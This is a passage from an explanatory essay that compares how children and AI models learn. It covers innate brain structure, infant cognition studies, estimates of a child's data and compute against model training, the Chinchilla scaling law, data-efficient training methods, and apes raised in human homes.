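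Results were better when the new task was closer to the old one. Shuvaev and his co-authors used the description of the photograph network to start a network that read house numbers. Training time fell from about twenty passes through the data to one, just as it did when they copied all the original parameters. The benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple visual features. The last two layers, which were specific to the original photographs, slowed learning. This suggests that inheriting general features of the visual world is useful, but that narrower knowledge can hinder learning.

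The experiments also differ from biology, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge. What the large network learns in one round feeds back into the small network, as if children inherited what their parents had learned, which does not happen in real evolution. The experiments therefore show that compact descriptions of skills exist, at least for fairly simple tasks, but not that natural selection could find them.

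### A brain that mostly learns from scratch

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the argument over innateness goes wrong by treating the brain as a single thing. In his post *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This part consists mainly of the cortex (the folded outer sheet) and the striatum beneath it, which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum at the back, which adds about 10%. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth and do not learn from scratch.

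Byrnes means that the outputs of the cortex help a newborn no more often than random outputs would. The cortex's learning algorithms, large-scale layout and settings, such as how fast each area learns, are still innate, so he does not mean that it is a blank slate. Even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would fit his definition, although he doubts that there are so many.

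On this view, much of Zador's evidence may be correct but concern a different part of the brain. Zador cites the defensive response of mice to a looming shape, which might be a bird of prey. Byrnes accepts that this response is innate and places it in the brainstem, where a circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. Innate parts of the brain can also guide learning in other parts. Byrnes imagines a bird born able to recognise good song but not to produce it. It could then learn to sing by trial and error, and the song would still be innate in the ordinary sense of the word.

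If the cortex is useless at birth, everything useful a newborn does must come from elsewhere. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who conclude that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. He warns that claims that newborns are clever need checking. For example, babies stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, which casts doubt on the report in many textbooks that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue.

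His other evidence is wiring that appears to be random. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, which seem to mix incoming signals in many different combinations. Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify all their connections, and the equivalent connections in fruit flies differ between genetically identical individuals. If the combination a given cell will carry is unpredictable, the cells that receive its signal must learn what it means before they can use it.

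Byrnes says that his confidence comes mostly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain. This is weak support for anyone who does not already accept his explanations.

One reader of the post pointed out that cells in the visual cortex already respond to lines at particular angles in animals that have never seen anything because researchers kept their eyelids shut. The reader also asked why evolution would leave the cortex to discover edges, when edges have been visible for as long as eyes have existed. Byrnes allows for learning before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open, and he suggests that the cortex may use them as practice data.

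That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since a supporter can attribute almost any early ability either to the brainstem or to learning in the womb. It also makes the distinction between learned and innate less clear, because if genes produce the waves and the waves train the cortex, the genome is in effect supplying training data.

### One algorithm across the cortex

Learning from scratch would help explain why the cortex looks so similar throughout. According to the cortical uniformity hypothesis, every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. Adults use different parts for seeing, hearing, moving, speaking and planning. If the hypothesis is right, these parts must differ largely because of the inputs they receive and what they have learned. Byrnes compares this to the transformer, which can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements, depending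 on its training data.

The cortex is only approximately uniform. Its parts have from three to more than six layers of cells, and one study that Byrnes cites distinguishes 180 areas. He treats these differences as variations in the settings of a single algorithm, partly because the three-layered cortex changes gradually into the six-layered cortex. One would not expect a series of working intermediates between two unrelated algorithms. Zador, who disagrees with Byrnes about how much is innate, also notes that the visual and auditory areas have quite similar wiring, and he suggests that the genome's limited capacity to specify wiring may favour general-purpose rules.

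A direct way to test the idea is to give one part of the cortex the input that normally goes to another. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT did this with ferrets, which are born at a very early stage of development. In newborn ferrets, the researchers removed the usual input to the hearing part of the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew there instead, so the auditory cortex received visual signals as it developed.

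Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and cells with similar preferences formed clusters. In a study the group published in 2000, ferrets with one rewired hemisphere learned to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light shown only to the normal hemisphere. When the researchers then showed a light only to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light, apparently having seen it with their auditory cortex.

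The experiments show that input strongly shapes what a piece of cortex does, but the rewired cortex was not equal to normal visual cortex. Its map of preferred angles was less orderly, and the animals' vision through it was less sharp. Some of the auditory area's original connections also survived. The experiments only swapped one sense for another, so they did not show that any piece of cortex could learn to plan or use language. The results are also compatible with a good deal of innate structure, as long as that structure suits both sight and hearing.

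### What infants know, and when

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, has long argued that infants start with more than a general ability to learn. She proposes that they are born with a few separate systems for representing objects, agents, number and space, which she calls core knowledge. An infant with the object system, for example, would expect a solid thing to hold together and to keep existing when it is out of sight.

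Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things, since they tend to look longer at what is new or unexpected. In an experiment published by Philip Kellman and Spelke in 1983, four-month-olds watched a rod move back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Afterwards they looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, which suggests that they had seen the moving rod as a single object. When Alan Slater and colleagues tried a similar experiment with newborns, the babies looked longer at the complete rod, as though they had seen two pieces. Either four-month-olds have learned that things that move together belong together, or newborns have the expectation but cannot yet see the motion well enough to apply it.

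Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues reported in 2009 that newborns no more than a few days old, after hearing sequences of either 4 or 12 sounds, looked longer at pictures with the matching number of objects. Babies this young have had hardly any chance to learn how sounds correspond to pictures. The result is therefore good evidence for an innate sense of rough quantity, though 4 and 12 are far apart and this sense is much more limited than arithmetic. The study doesn't show which part of the brain is responsible.

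Some psychologists have proposed that infants also judge character. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the 2007 experiment that started this line of work. Babies of 6 and 10 months watched a puppet fail to climb a steep hill. One character bumped it up the hill and another bumped it down. When offered both characters, the babies tended to reach for the helper. Critics suggested that the babies simply liked the character they had seen when the climber bounced. From later experiments, Hamlin reported that the babies' choices depended on a social cue, whether the climber looked towards its goal, rather than on the bouncing.

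The result has not held up well in other laboratories. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Of the 32 infants, 16 chose the helper, as expected by chance. ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, then tested hundreds of infants across dozens of laboratories. Its report, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, found evidence against the preference in the hill experiment and concluded that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later or does not exist.

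Other versions of the experiment may work better. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used online puppet shows in which one character returned a lost ball and another took it away. Eleven-month-olds looked more at the helper, but the preference became unreliable when a character acted inconsistently just once in five times. They also cite a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many studies, in which the general preference remains when the failed replications are included. Their own experiment is not an independent confirmation, since Hamlin is one of its authors.

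Even a robust preference at eleven months would be weak evidence about what is innate, because infants could have learned it by then. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has already been awake for 4 million seconds, and an eleven-month-old has spent much of a year with people who help it or get in its way.

### Looking inside the infant brain

Brain scans can show what infants distinguish before they are able to reach for anything. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned 130 awake two-month-olds and got usable data from 101. The babies saw three pictures from each of twelve categories, including cats, trees, shopping carts and rubber ducks. The researchers then compared the patterns of brain activity for every pair of pictures. If the brain groups things by category, pictures of two different cats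 should produce more similar patterns than pictures of a cat and a tree.

The babies' ventral visual cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise things, grouped objects by category, even after the researchers allowed for the objects' size, shape and colour. It also separated animals from inanimate things, though much less clearly at two months than at older ages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to that division, two-month-olds scored about 0.20, nine-month-olds 0.55 and adults 0.66. A neighbouring area that also responds to objects in adults did not group them by category at two months or even at nine.

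These results count against the view that the cortex does nothing orderly for the first few months, but they do not show that the categories are innate. The infants' patterns of activity were more like those in an artificial network trained on many images than those in an untrained network with the same architecture. So learning from images can produce features like the infants', but evolution might too. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether two months of seeing was enough or whether some biological mechanism sets up the categories in advance. They point out that two-month-olds have had only blurred vision with poor colour to learn from.

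The researchers plan to compare the premature and full-term babies in their sample, which may help to settle the question. The sample included 29 babies born early, and the researchers counted every baby's age from the due date, so a premature baby has been seeing for longer than a full-term baby of the same corrected age. The premature babies' categories should therefore be more advanced if visual experience matters most, but not if the timetable is mostly biological.

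In a university announcement republished by Technology Networks, team leader Rhodri Cusack says babies learn "much more quickly than today's AI models". That may well be true, but the scans cannot establish it until researchers know how much of what the scans show was learned rather than innate.

Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, made a more careful attempt to measure experience alongside brain activity. They scanned 32 infants aged two to nine months, most of whom could not yet crawl. In adults, three areas of cortex respond more to places, such as rooms and streets, than to faces or objects. All three already did so in the infants, so this response does not depend on practice in finding one's way around. If the difference came from slowly accumulating visual experience, one would expect it to grow with age. It did not grow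 measurably, though a sample of this size could easily miss a gradual change.

To find out how much experience the babies had, the researchers texted 222 parents at random times to ask what their child was doing. They estimate that a two-month-old has spent about 146 waking hours in motion, usually in someone's arms or a pram, and 62 of those hours facing forwards. By the sample's median age of 4.9 months, the figures are 522 and 338 hours. Sixty-two hours is very little compared with a childhood, but it amounts to more than 200,000 seconds of moving images, which might be enough for a fast learner.

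### Did evolution do the training?

If children start with useful biases and perhaps some knowledge, one can object that they only appear to learn from little data, because evolution did most of the training before they were born. Zador describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns during its life. In the outer loop, natural selection adjusts what animals are born with, drawing on the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. An artificial network that starts from random numbers has to do the work of both loops, which would help explain why it needs more data than a child does.

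The usual reply is that evolution produced the learner but not its learned parameters. When developers reuse a trained network for a new task, they normally copy most or all of its parameters. A parent passes on nothing comparable. Zador himself makes this distinction, noting that anything learned through evolution must fit in the genome. Byrnes rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" because it suggests that the cortex can do useful things from the start.

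The reply is right that the genome is far too small to hold anything like a copy of a language model's training text. A trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, take up more than 5,000 times as much space as the genome, and developers train leading models on many trillions. But size is a poor measure of usefulness. The genomic bottleneck experiments show that a description hundreds of times smaller than a network can preserve most of a skill. The genome could therefore contain a good deal of condensed knowledge about objects, faces or places, though the evidence from infants does not yet show how much it does contain.

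The argument from infants allows for inherited knowledge, because that knowledge counts as part of the software. A child that evolution had pre-trained would still start from at most 750 megabytes and learn from a limited childhood, so the conclusion that a compact program exists would still follow. That program would be harder to find, however, because researchers might work out a few general principles of learning but not hundreds of megabytes of evolved detail.

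In her draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which gives an idea of how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search. She multiplied the activity of all the animals alive at any one time, roughly 10²⁵ FLOP per second, by a period on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds. A data centre capable of 10²¹ FLOP per second, which would take something like a million modern AI chips, would need about 3 trillion years to do as much, so nobody would find the software if blind search on that scale were the only way to find it.

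A search designed by researchers should take much less computation than evolution did. Evolution selects changes by their effect on the number of offspring, and most of what determines that number, such as disease or the weather, has nothing to do with intelligence. Evolution also has no equivalent of backpropagation, which calculates how each number in a network should change. Researchers can also copy features of the brain. For example, the visual cortex partly inspired convolutional networks, which look for the same small pattern everywhere in an image.

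10⁴¹ FLOP could also be an underestimate, because of a selection effect that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described in a 2012 paper on evolutionary arguments about AI. Only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to do the calculation. Even if evolution usually fails to produce intelligence with this much computing, people would still find themselves on a planet where it succeeded. The total is therefore the computing evolution used in one successful case, which may have been a very lucky one.

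The basic organisation of the neocortex, which is most of the human cortex, was in place about 100 million years ago, while modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If he is right, nearly all of evolution's search went into something that mice already have, and the missing idea is unlikely to lie in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, as Deutsch supposes.

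## How much data and computing a child uses, compared with a machine

According to premises 3 and 4, a child learns from limited experience and with limited calculation. How limited the experience looks depends on what one counts. A child hears far fewer words than a language model gets in training, but its eyes may send its brain as many bytes as all the text on the internet contains.

### Words

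Until recently, estimates of how much speech a child hears relied on a few hours or days of recording. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Princeton University project that put cameras and microphones in the homes of fifteen American families and ran them for 12 to 14 hours a day over the first 1,000 days of each child's life. The researchers have so far analysed eight of the children, each with 495 to 990 days of recordings. Software picked out and transcribed the speech around each child, which came to roughly 6 to 27 million words per child.

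These totals include adults talking to each other and leave out whatever the child heard away from home, but they can still be used to check guesses. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a parent's essay criticising the AI industry, gives an estimate that is meant to be "ludicrously high". It assumes that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day, which comes to 105,120,000 words in four years. The essay suggests that the real number is ten to a hundred times lower. But 27 million words in at most 990 days is at least 27,000 words a day, or about 40 million in four years, so the estimate is less than three times too high for a child in a talkative home.

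Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, extends the count to adulthood in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that would come to 210 million words over 18 years, and he gives the total as about 200 million tokens. The Princeton recordings support a figure of that size, since the rate in the most talkative household would come to about 180 million words over the same period, not counting reading.

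Patel estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times his figure for a person, and 200 trillion is a million times that figure. He calls the gap "close to a million fold", which is the upper end of his range.

Patel describes similar gaps in other skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting sixteen years of watching how things move, he claims, that is at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for self-driving cars. He does not give the companies' figures. Sixteen years at sixteen waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours, so his claim implies at least 90 million hours of driving data. A company that has collected that much may not have needed all of it.

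Some people explain the gap by saying that evolution gave children a head start. Patel replies that a head start would not explain why a model needs so much data to learn each further skill after pre-training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. According to Patel, developers pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times when a student would practise it once or twice. This is a good reply to the claim that inherited knowledge explains the whole gap, but it is weaker against the view, which Patel accepts, that evolution supplied a better way of learning.

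### Sight

Yann LeCun argues that comparing word counts leaves out most of what a child learns from. In a March 2024 interview, recorded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, and calculated from this that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. By his figures, that is about fifty times as much data as 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read.

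*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checks the calculation. Four years at sixteen waking hours a day is about 84 million seconds, and at 20 megabytes per second, that makes 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes. The multiplication is right, but the rate may be too high. The same post cites an estimate of 8.75 megabits per second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes per second for both, which would lower the total to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

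LeCun's own figures have moved in the same direction. In his earlier comparison, the child had fifty times as much data. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports him as arguing that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through vision, roughly the same as all the text on the internet.

A bigger problem is that bytes measure how much signal arrives, not how much anyone could learn from it. At 2 megabytes per second, a baby who stares at a ceiling for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes. An hour of conversation at Patel's rate of 2,000 words takes up about 10 kilobytes as text. The ceiling provides about 700,000 times as many bytes, but few people would say it teaches the baby that much more. What a baby sees changes little from one moment to the next, and much of the detail, such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree, is impossible to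 predict and useless to remember.

LeCun's approach to AI takes this into account. His systems learn an abstract description of the scene in a video and predict how that description will change, rather than predicting every pixel, so they can ignore detail that no one could guess. If a good learner should throw away most of what it sees, the raw byte count exaggerates the child's useful data. Repetition still has some value, since seeing one cup from a hundred angles may be how a child learns that cups keep their shape. But nobody knows how to convert such experience into an equivalent amount of text.

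Patel estimates that everything a person senses by adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, though he does not explain how he converted it. Counting this data would reduce the gap between how much data a machine and a person use to roughly a thousandfold. He also doubts that sensory data makes people intelligent, since blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

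Premise 3 holds whichever count is right. Developers could easily store even LeCun's original 10¹⁵ bytes of video on about fifty large hard disks. If their data is inadequate, then, they lack the right kind of experience rather than a large enough quantity.

### How many operations a brain needs

Brains do not perform floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can count a brain's FLOP directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) asked how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than thirty experts.

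The method he trusts most starts from the signals that nerve cells send each other. When a cell fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which affects other cells through the synapses. What happens inside a cell can affect how well a person performs a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends out, so a computer that reproduced those signals could leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

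Carlsmith assumes that the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses and estimates that an average synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second. Together, these ranges give 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses every second. Some nerve cells can fire more than a hundred times a second, but the brain could not supply enough energy for all of them to do so. According to one study he cites, an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per cell would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

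The simplest estimate is that each spike requires one operation. A spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can represent that with a single addition. Real synapses may be more complicated, and the computer also has to work out when each cell fires and how learning changes the connections. Carlsmith's overall range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second allows for a hundred operations per spike even at the highest spike count.

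He checked this against other methods. One starts with the computing needed to do the job of a part of the brain that engineers can roughly imitate, then scales up to the whole brain. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with 10⁹ calculations per second, which he scaled up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, so by one calculation it can perform at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second.

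Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and he sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, that he is not a neuroscientist himself, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### Eighteen years of calculation

Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, counting sleep because the brain stays active then. The compute of a childhood is that number multiplied by the brain's operations per second. Published estimates for training the largest AI models reach about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a newer model that used more would strengthen the comparison.

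| FLOP per second | Total over 18 years | Largest training run, in childhoods |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 5.7 × 10²¹ | about 88,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (his best guess) | 5.7 × 10²³ | about 880 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of his range) | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | about 9 |
| 10²¹ (he thinks more than this unlikely) | 5.7 × 10²⁹ | about 0.0009 |

Developers therefore already use more compute than a childhood does at both ends of Carlsmith's main range, though only nine times as much at the high end. The conclusion would fail if a brain's work took more than about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is plausible. In an informal poll that Carlsmith cites, taken at a workshop on copying whole brains into computers, most people seemed to think this would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Emulating a brain may require more detail than a program that only has to learn as well as one. But anyone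 who thinks important computation happens in the chemistry inside cells should not accept the compute half of premise 6.

For her estimate based on a human lifetime, Ajeya Cotra multiplied Carlsmith's median estimate of the brain's computing speed by thirty years, which gave about 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied that by roughly 1,000, partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts and partly because current models need much more data than people do. The result, 10²⁷ FLOP, is twice the largest training run.

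Steven Byrnes argues in *Brain-inspired AGI* that Cotra's multiplier counts the inefficiency of computers twice, because Carlsmith's figure already estimates what a computer would need to do what the brain does. Byrnes thinks the true multiplier is well below 1, since programmers who understood how the brain learns would not have to simulate its neurons. That is fair for the right software, but Cotra's multiplier still makes sense as an allowance for today's software.

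A computer also needs memory and the ability to move data quickly, and Carlsmith notes that these often limit brain simulations more than arithmetic does. Time could be another limit. Byrnes points out that if a learner had to spend tens of thousands of hours handling real objects and talking to people, a faster computer would not shorten that time. He considers this unlikely, and expects that video, books and virtual worlds could supply nearly all the experience at high speed.

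A child may use far more compute per word than a machine does. At Carlsmith's best guess, a brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations for each of Patel's 200 million tokens. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 10 to 100 trillion tokens uses between 5 × 10¹² and 5 × 10¹³ per token, so the child uses roughly 60 to 600 times as much. Most of a brain's activity has nothing to do with language, and at the low end of Carlsmith's range the difference disappears. Still, the comparison raises the question of whether a machine could learn from less data if it did more calculation on each piece.

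### Would larger models close the gap?

The obvious way to do more calculation per token is to use a larger network. Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, whereas a brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Larger models learn more from the same text, so perhaps a model the size of a brain would learn as efficiently as a brain.

A scaling law makes it possible to calculate how much size could help. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula, usually called the Chinchilla law after a model they went on to train:

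L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters and D the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little data. The constants A, B, E, a and b come from the fit.

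Suppose a developer starts with the best possible balance between N and D for a fixed amount of compute. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so adding 1% to the parameters means giving up about 1% of the data. The first change lowers the loss by about a × A/N^a hundredths, and the second raises it by about b × B/D^b hundredths. At the best balance these must cancel, since otherwise the developer could improve the model by shifting compute from one to the other:

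a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Dividing by a shows that A/N^a equals b/a times B/D^b. The two terms together, which make up all the loss above E, therefore come to:

(1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The term A/N^a shrinks to zero, and the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′. For the loss to stay the same:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

B cancels, and rearranging gives the largest possible saving in data:

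D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

In the original fit, a was 0.3392 and b was 0.2849, so an infinitely large model would need less data by a factor of about 8.5. Patel gives the factor as about ten.

The original constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points, recovered from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart. The new values were 0.3478 for a and 0.3658 for b. Hoffmann and his co-authors confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. The corrected law implies that developers should use about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the original constants implied about 70.

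With the new constants, the saving falls to about 7.1. Besiroglu and colleagues give each exponent a standard error of about 0.02, and changing either exponent by that much leaves the saving between 6.6 and 7.8.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens for each, or 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected scaling law, an infinitely large model could match its loss with about 190 billion tokens. That is still nearly a thousand times Patel's estimate for a childhood, and Chinchilla is small by current standards.

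Patel says that different constants would not change the nature of the result, which is true for any constants close to these. But if a and b were equal, the saving would be a factor of 2^(1/b), which reaches a thousand once b falls to about 0.1. The conclusion therefore depends on the measured exponents as well as the form of the equation.

The derivation also requires that the two kinds of extra loss simply add up. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law in which the number of parameters and the amount of data interact. In most of its comparisons, this law predicts the loss of larger or longer training runs better than the Chinchilla law does. In one set, its error was about a third of the Chinchilla law's for bigger models and less than half for more data. Even a formula that fits well may have unreliable constants. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that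 A and a tend to move together, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other. For this reason, a standard fitting procedure described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) starts from thousands of different guesses and keeps the best result.

Most importantly, the calculation covers only transformers trained by one particular method on a large supply of text. It gives strong reason to doubt that enlarging such a model would let it learn from as little data as a child does. It cannot be used to estimate how much data a different method would need, and even small changes to the method alter the exponents.

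### Getting more out of the same text

Until recently, developers had little reason to use data sparingly, because they could always collect more, but that is changing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% and the compute used for pre-training quadruples. They asked how best to train a model when data is scarce and compute is unlimited. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of text from web pages, the same number of tokens as Patel's figure for a childhood.

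The simplest way to use more compute on a fixed text is to train on it repeatedly. Earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, summarised in *q0* (2026), found that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for about four passes, after which its value declines. Kim and his co-authors found that too many passes eventually make a model worse. It begins to overfit, meaning that it memorises accidental details of its training text and predicts other text less well. Extra parameters had the same effect. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers had chosen the best number of passes for each.

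The remedy was much stronger regularisation, which means any technique that discourages a network from fitting accidents in the data. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. A parameter then stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. The best setting for the larger networks was about thirty times the usual one. With it, larger networks were consistently better, and the loss fell along a new curve:

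L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is in billions of parameters. The exponent of 1.02 is three times the corresponding one in the Chinchilla law, so loss fell much faster with size than that law would suggest, but the benefit also levelled off sooner. Even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best result without the extra regularisation.

Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each network starts from different random numbers and sees the text in a different order, so each may learn different patterns. Three networks of 300 million parameters together reached a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single network of any size. They estimate that the loss would fall to 3.17 with an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size.

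To express these gains as data, the researchers worked out how much text the ordinary recipe would need to match each result. It would need 2.09 times as much to match the best single network they trained, rising to 2.29 times in the estimated limit of infinite size. To match an ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, it would need 3.75 times as much, and the estimated limit for ensembles was 5.17 times. The two limits are less trustworthy than the other figures because they come from extending fitted curves to infinity, not from networks the researchers trained.

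These improvements carried over to simple tests of science and everyday physical knowledge, on which the best ensemble beat the best ordinary network by about 9% on average. To make the finished system smaller, Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks write text, then trained a single network on that text together with the original. The single network kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of the size. *q0* describes a way to reduce the computing needed for training too, by saving copies of one network at different stages of a single run and combining them, instead of training each member from scratch.

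Kim and colleagues also report a larger saving, 17.5-fold, in the data needed for mathematical training. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already pre-trained, and trained it on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly above the 39.2% that a single model reached by ordinary training on all 73 billion tokens. Some of this saving came from replacing inefficient training settings. Using smaller batches of text and repeating the data raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8% with the same 4 billion tokens. Because the models had already been pre-trained, their situation was more like that of an adult taking a course than a child learning to talk.

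These gains are far smaller than the gap between models and children. Multiplying the 5.17-fold saving by the 8.5-fold saving from the Chinchilla law gives only 44, and even that is too generous because both figures include the benefit of larger networks. The gap in words is at least 50,000-fold, and it is about a thousandfold even by Patel's generous count of sensory experience. The gain also seems unlikely to grow with scale. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the loss fell at nearly the same rate under every recipe, so they expect the better recipes to save a roughly constant proportion of the data.

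A fivefold saving may not be the limit. Researchers relied on weight decay and ensembles when datasets were small, before the internet made these techniques seem unnecessary for language models. Kim and colleagues got their results mostly by bringing them back and tuning them properly, without changing the transformer or its objective. We can't predict from their experiments or the Chinchilla law how much a new learning algorithm could save.

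## What happens when the learner, the experience or the upbringing is changed

Counting a child's words and calculations does not show which of them the child needs. One way to find out is to compare cases that differ in one main respect, such as a chimpanzee raised in a family home, a child raised with hardly any attention, or a child who cannot see, hear or walk. Most of these cases would be unethical to arrange, so the evidence comes largely from accident and neglect, and few of the comparisons isolate a single difference.

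### Chimpanzees in human homes

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months with their son Donald, who was ten months old when she arrived. They dressed, fed and tested the two alike. Gua learned to use a spoon and a cup sooner than Donald, and at first she responded correctly to more spoken phrases. By the end Donald responded correctly to more phrases than she did, and Gua never learned to speak.

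Keith and Catherine Hayes tried for much longer, adopting a chimpanzee called Viki soon after her birth in 1947 and keeping her until she died at about seven. They coached her for years, at first by shaping her lips with their fingers, and she learned to say hoarse versions of "mama", "papa", "cup" and perhaps "up".

Speech was an unfair test, because chimpanzees have poor control over their voices. In 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned more than a hundred signs. Herbert Terrace ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim but became sceptical, reporting in 1979 that Nim largely repeated what his teachers had just signed, and that his sequences of signs, unlike a child's sentences, hardly grew longer over time.

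Each project followed only one animal, but the difference from a child is so great that the small sample hardly matters. A human home does not produce human intelligence in every learner, so a good part of the explanation must be what the child starts with.

Upbringing did affect the apes, though. In 1993 Michael Tomasello, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger compared how well toddlers and apes copied unfamiliar actions on objects. Apes raised among people did about as well as the toddlers, and much better than apes raised by their own mothers.

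### One set of tests for apes and toddlers

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) looked for the abilities that set young children apart from other apes. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees and orangutans lived in sanctuaries and a care centre, in close contact with their human carers.

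Ten of the tasks concerned the physical world. In one, participants had to keep track of a reward after the experimenter moved its container. In another, they had to use a noise to work out which container held the reward. The other six tasks were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution an adult had demonstrated.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
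|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

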